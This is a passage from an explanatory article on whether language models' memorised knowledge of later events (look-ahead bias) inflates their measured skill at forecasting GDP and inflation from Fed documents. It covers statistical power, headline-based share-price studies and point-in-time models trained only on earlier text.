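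Even a perfect membership score would not show whether a forecast used memory. A model's unfair advantage comes from having read about 2022 in training, not from having seen the June 2021 statement, which a forecaster at the time could also read.

### The value of memory in a forecast

To test whether the models used their memory when reading Fed documents, the researchers added each model's readings to a program that estimates GDP growth in the current quarter. The program uses monthly indicators, such as employment and housing starts, as they stood on the forecast date.

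The models answered questions about the latest Fed document, such as whether it described the risks of rising inflation as high or low. The researchers converted the answers into five numbers, covering the policy stance, inflation risk, growth risk, uncertainty and guidance on future rates, and used a regression to combine these with the indicators. They made 150 monthly forecasts covering 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, leaving out the second and third quarters of 2020.

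They then calculated how much lower the typical forecast error was with a model that could know the outcome than with the matched reader. The 2024 checkpoint had the largest advantage, with errors of 1.895 points compared with 1.962:

(1.962 − 1.895)/1.962 ≈ 3.4 percent

Across this checkpoint and the seven modern models, the advantage ranged from −0.9 to +3.4 percent and was not statistically significant for any of them. But a true advantage would have to be at least 8.8 to 13.1 percent, depending on the model, for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time, so the test would usually miss a true advantage of 3 percent.

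The comparison found no effect of memory, but it does not rule one out. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2024 checkpoint runs from −2.7 to +12.6 percent, so the data are compatible with memory not helping at all and also with memory reducing the error by a tenth. A reduction that large would seriously distort a test of forecasting skill.

For the inflation forecasts, the advantage ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 percent across the same eight models, and no confidence interval extended above +3.5 percent. A large benefit from memory is therefore unlikely, at least with this way of using the text.

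Even a precise estimate for GDP would be hard to interpret. Without any text, the program's error was 1.913, slightly worse than the 1.890 from always predicting the average of past growth. Adding the matched reader's answers raised the error to 1.962, while adding the 2024 checkpoint's lowered it to 1.895. Nearly three-quarters of the checkpoint's 3.4 percent advantage therefore comes from the matched reader making the forecasts worse. The same pattern would appear if the matched reader were weak and added noise, or if the checkpoint were strong and used its memory.

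The design also limits how memory could affect the forecast. The questions were about what the document described, so a model could answer from the text even if it remembered what happened next. The researchers also asked each question in three wordings and set the reading to zero if the answers conflicted. This happened for about half of OLMo-2-7B's readings on policy stance and growth risk. Without this rule and a related adjustment, the advantages ranged from −3.0 to +1.3 percent, so these choices mattered about as much as the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

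### Why 50 quarters are too few

The 150 forecasts contain much less information than 150 independent forecasts would, because each quarter's outcome is the target of three of them. The error measure also squares each miss, so a few extreme quarters can decide the comparison.

Without 2021, all eight models that could know the outcome did worse than the matched reader, by 0.3 to 5.1 percent. Without 2020, they did as well or better, by up to 7.7 percent. This is probably because the matched reader did poorly in 2021, not because the models remembered that year's recovery. The 2011 checkpoint, which could not have known about the recovery, also went from slightly ahead to 4.1 percent behind when the researchers left out 2021.

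More data would help only slowly, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of quarters. If the test can now detect an advantage of 8.8 percent, detecting one of 3.4 percent equally reliably would take (8.8/3.4)² ≈ 6.7 times as many quarters. If it can now detect only 13.1 percent, it would take about 15 times as many. The total would be roughly 335 to 740 quarters, or 84 to 186 years, of equally noisy data.

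Share prices provide far more observations. Yan and colleagues had models classify 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They compared the answers of the DatedGPT model from the year before each headline with those of the 2024 model. When the difference between the two answers was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 0.264 percentage points higher, after controlling for the earlier model's answer. The *t*-statistic was 10.65, where about 2 is usually enough for significance. With only 50 headlines and the same amount of noise, it would have been about

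10.65 × √(50/61,290) ≈ 0.3

The effect would have been just as large, but the test would almost certainly have missed it.

A well-designed test can sometimes find a small effect in a short economic series. In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) predicted the distribution of US growth for 70 target quarters. Adding a measure of disagreement that appeared in the Fed's minutes but not in its votes reduced the forecast loss by 4.1 percent, and the result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They had fixed their two main tests before making any forecasts. They also predicted average growth over four quarters, which is less volatile than single-quarter growth, and used a loss that does not square the errors. Their result concerns the value of the minutes rather than of memory, and the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, 50 quarters might be less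 limiting with a design like this.

### Small models and few training dates

ChronoGPT is weak at interpreting text. According to He and colleagues, a Qwen model of similar size was trained on about 31 times as much text, and an automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers to Qwen's only 13 to 17 percent of the time. In the headline test, ChronoGPT's 2024 model showed no significant benefit from look-ahead, even with all 61,290 headlines. Yan and colleagues attribute this to its poor overall performance. If it could not use knowledge of later events to improve its predictions in that test, its failure to do so on 50 quarters is weak evidence that the Fed forecasts are free of look-ahead.

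Comparing a small model trained only on earlier text with a larger modern one also mixes the effects of memory and ability. A study by He and colleagues used both kinds of model to choose shares from news. The return relative to risk was 0.95 for the small model, ChronoGPT, and 1.76 for a larger one, so the researchers concluded that at least 54 percent of the predictability remains without look-ahead. The rest could come from memory or from better reading, and the comparison can't separate the two.

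Larger memory-free models should reduce this problem. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The largest averaged 58.1 percent on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 48.9 for ChronoGPT and 69.2 for Gemma-3-4B, a modern model of about the same size. The researchers attribute the gap between memory-free and ordinary models largely to scale. But the modern Gemma-3-1B scored 58.5 with about a quarter of the parameters, so model size can't be the whole explanation. The amount and quality of training text presumably matter too.

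The newer families, DatedGPT and the models of Kelly and colleagues, start in 2013, which is too late for the Fed forecasts. The forecasting program needs readings of documents from 2000 onwards to fit its regression, and only ChronoGPT covers the whole period. Yearly cutoffs also exclude information that was available at the time. The checkpoint that reads a statement from December 2021 was trained on nothing from that year, although a forecaster then would have known that prices had been rising for months. A modern model's advantage could come partly from having this background, and that part would be mistaken for look-ahead in the comparison.

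A model that can't have memorised the outcomes can be larger if only one training cutoff is needed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. It can't have memorised the outcomes of modern Fed decisions, but it also lacks most of the background needed to interpret the statements. Unfamiliar language can also lower scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on modern text, fell from 48.2 to 41.2 on a benchmark after the questions were rewritten for a pre-1800 setting. A model trained on old text could have the reverse problem with modern documents.

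Memory-free models are much easier to produce for forecasts from numbers alone. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) first trained a model with one million parameters on artificial series, then adapted it to each vintage of US economic data using further artificial series based on the figures available at the time. Each adaptation takes nine minutes, so researchers can have a separate model for every month. These models can't read a Fed statement, so they can replace only the numerical part of the comparison.
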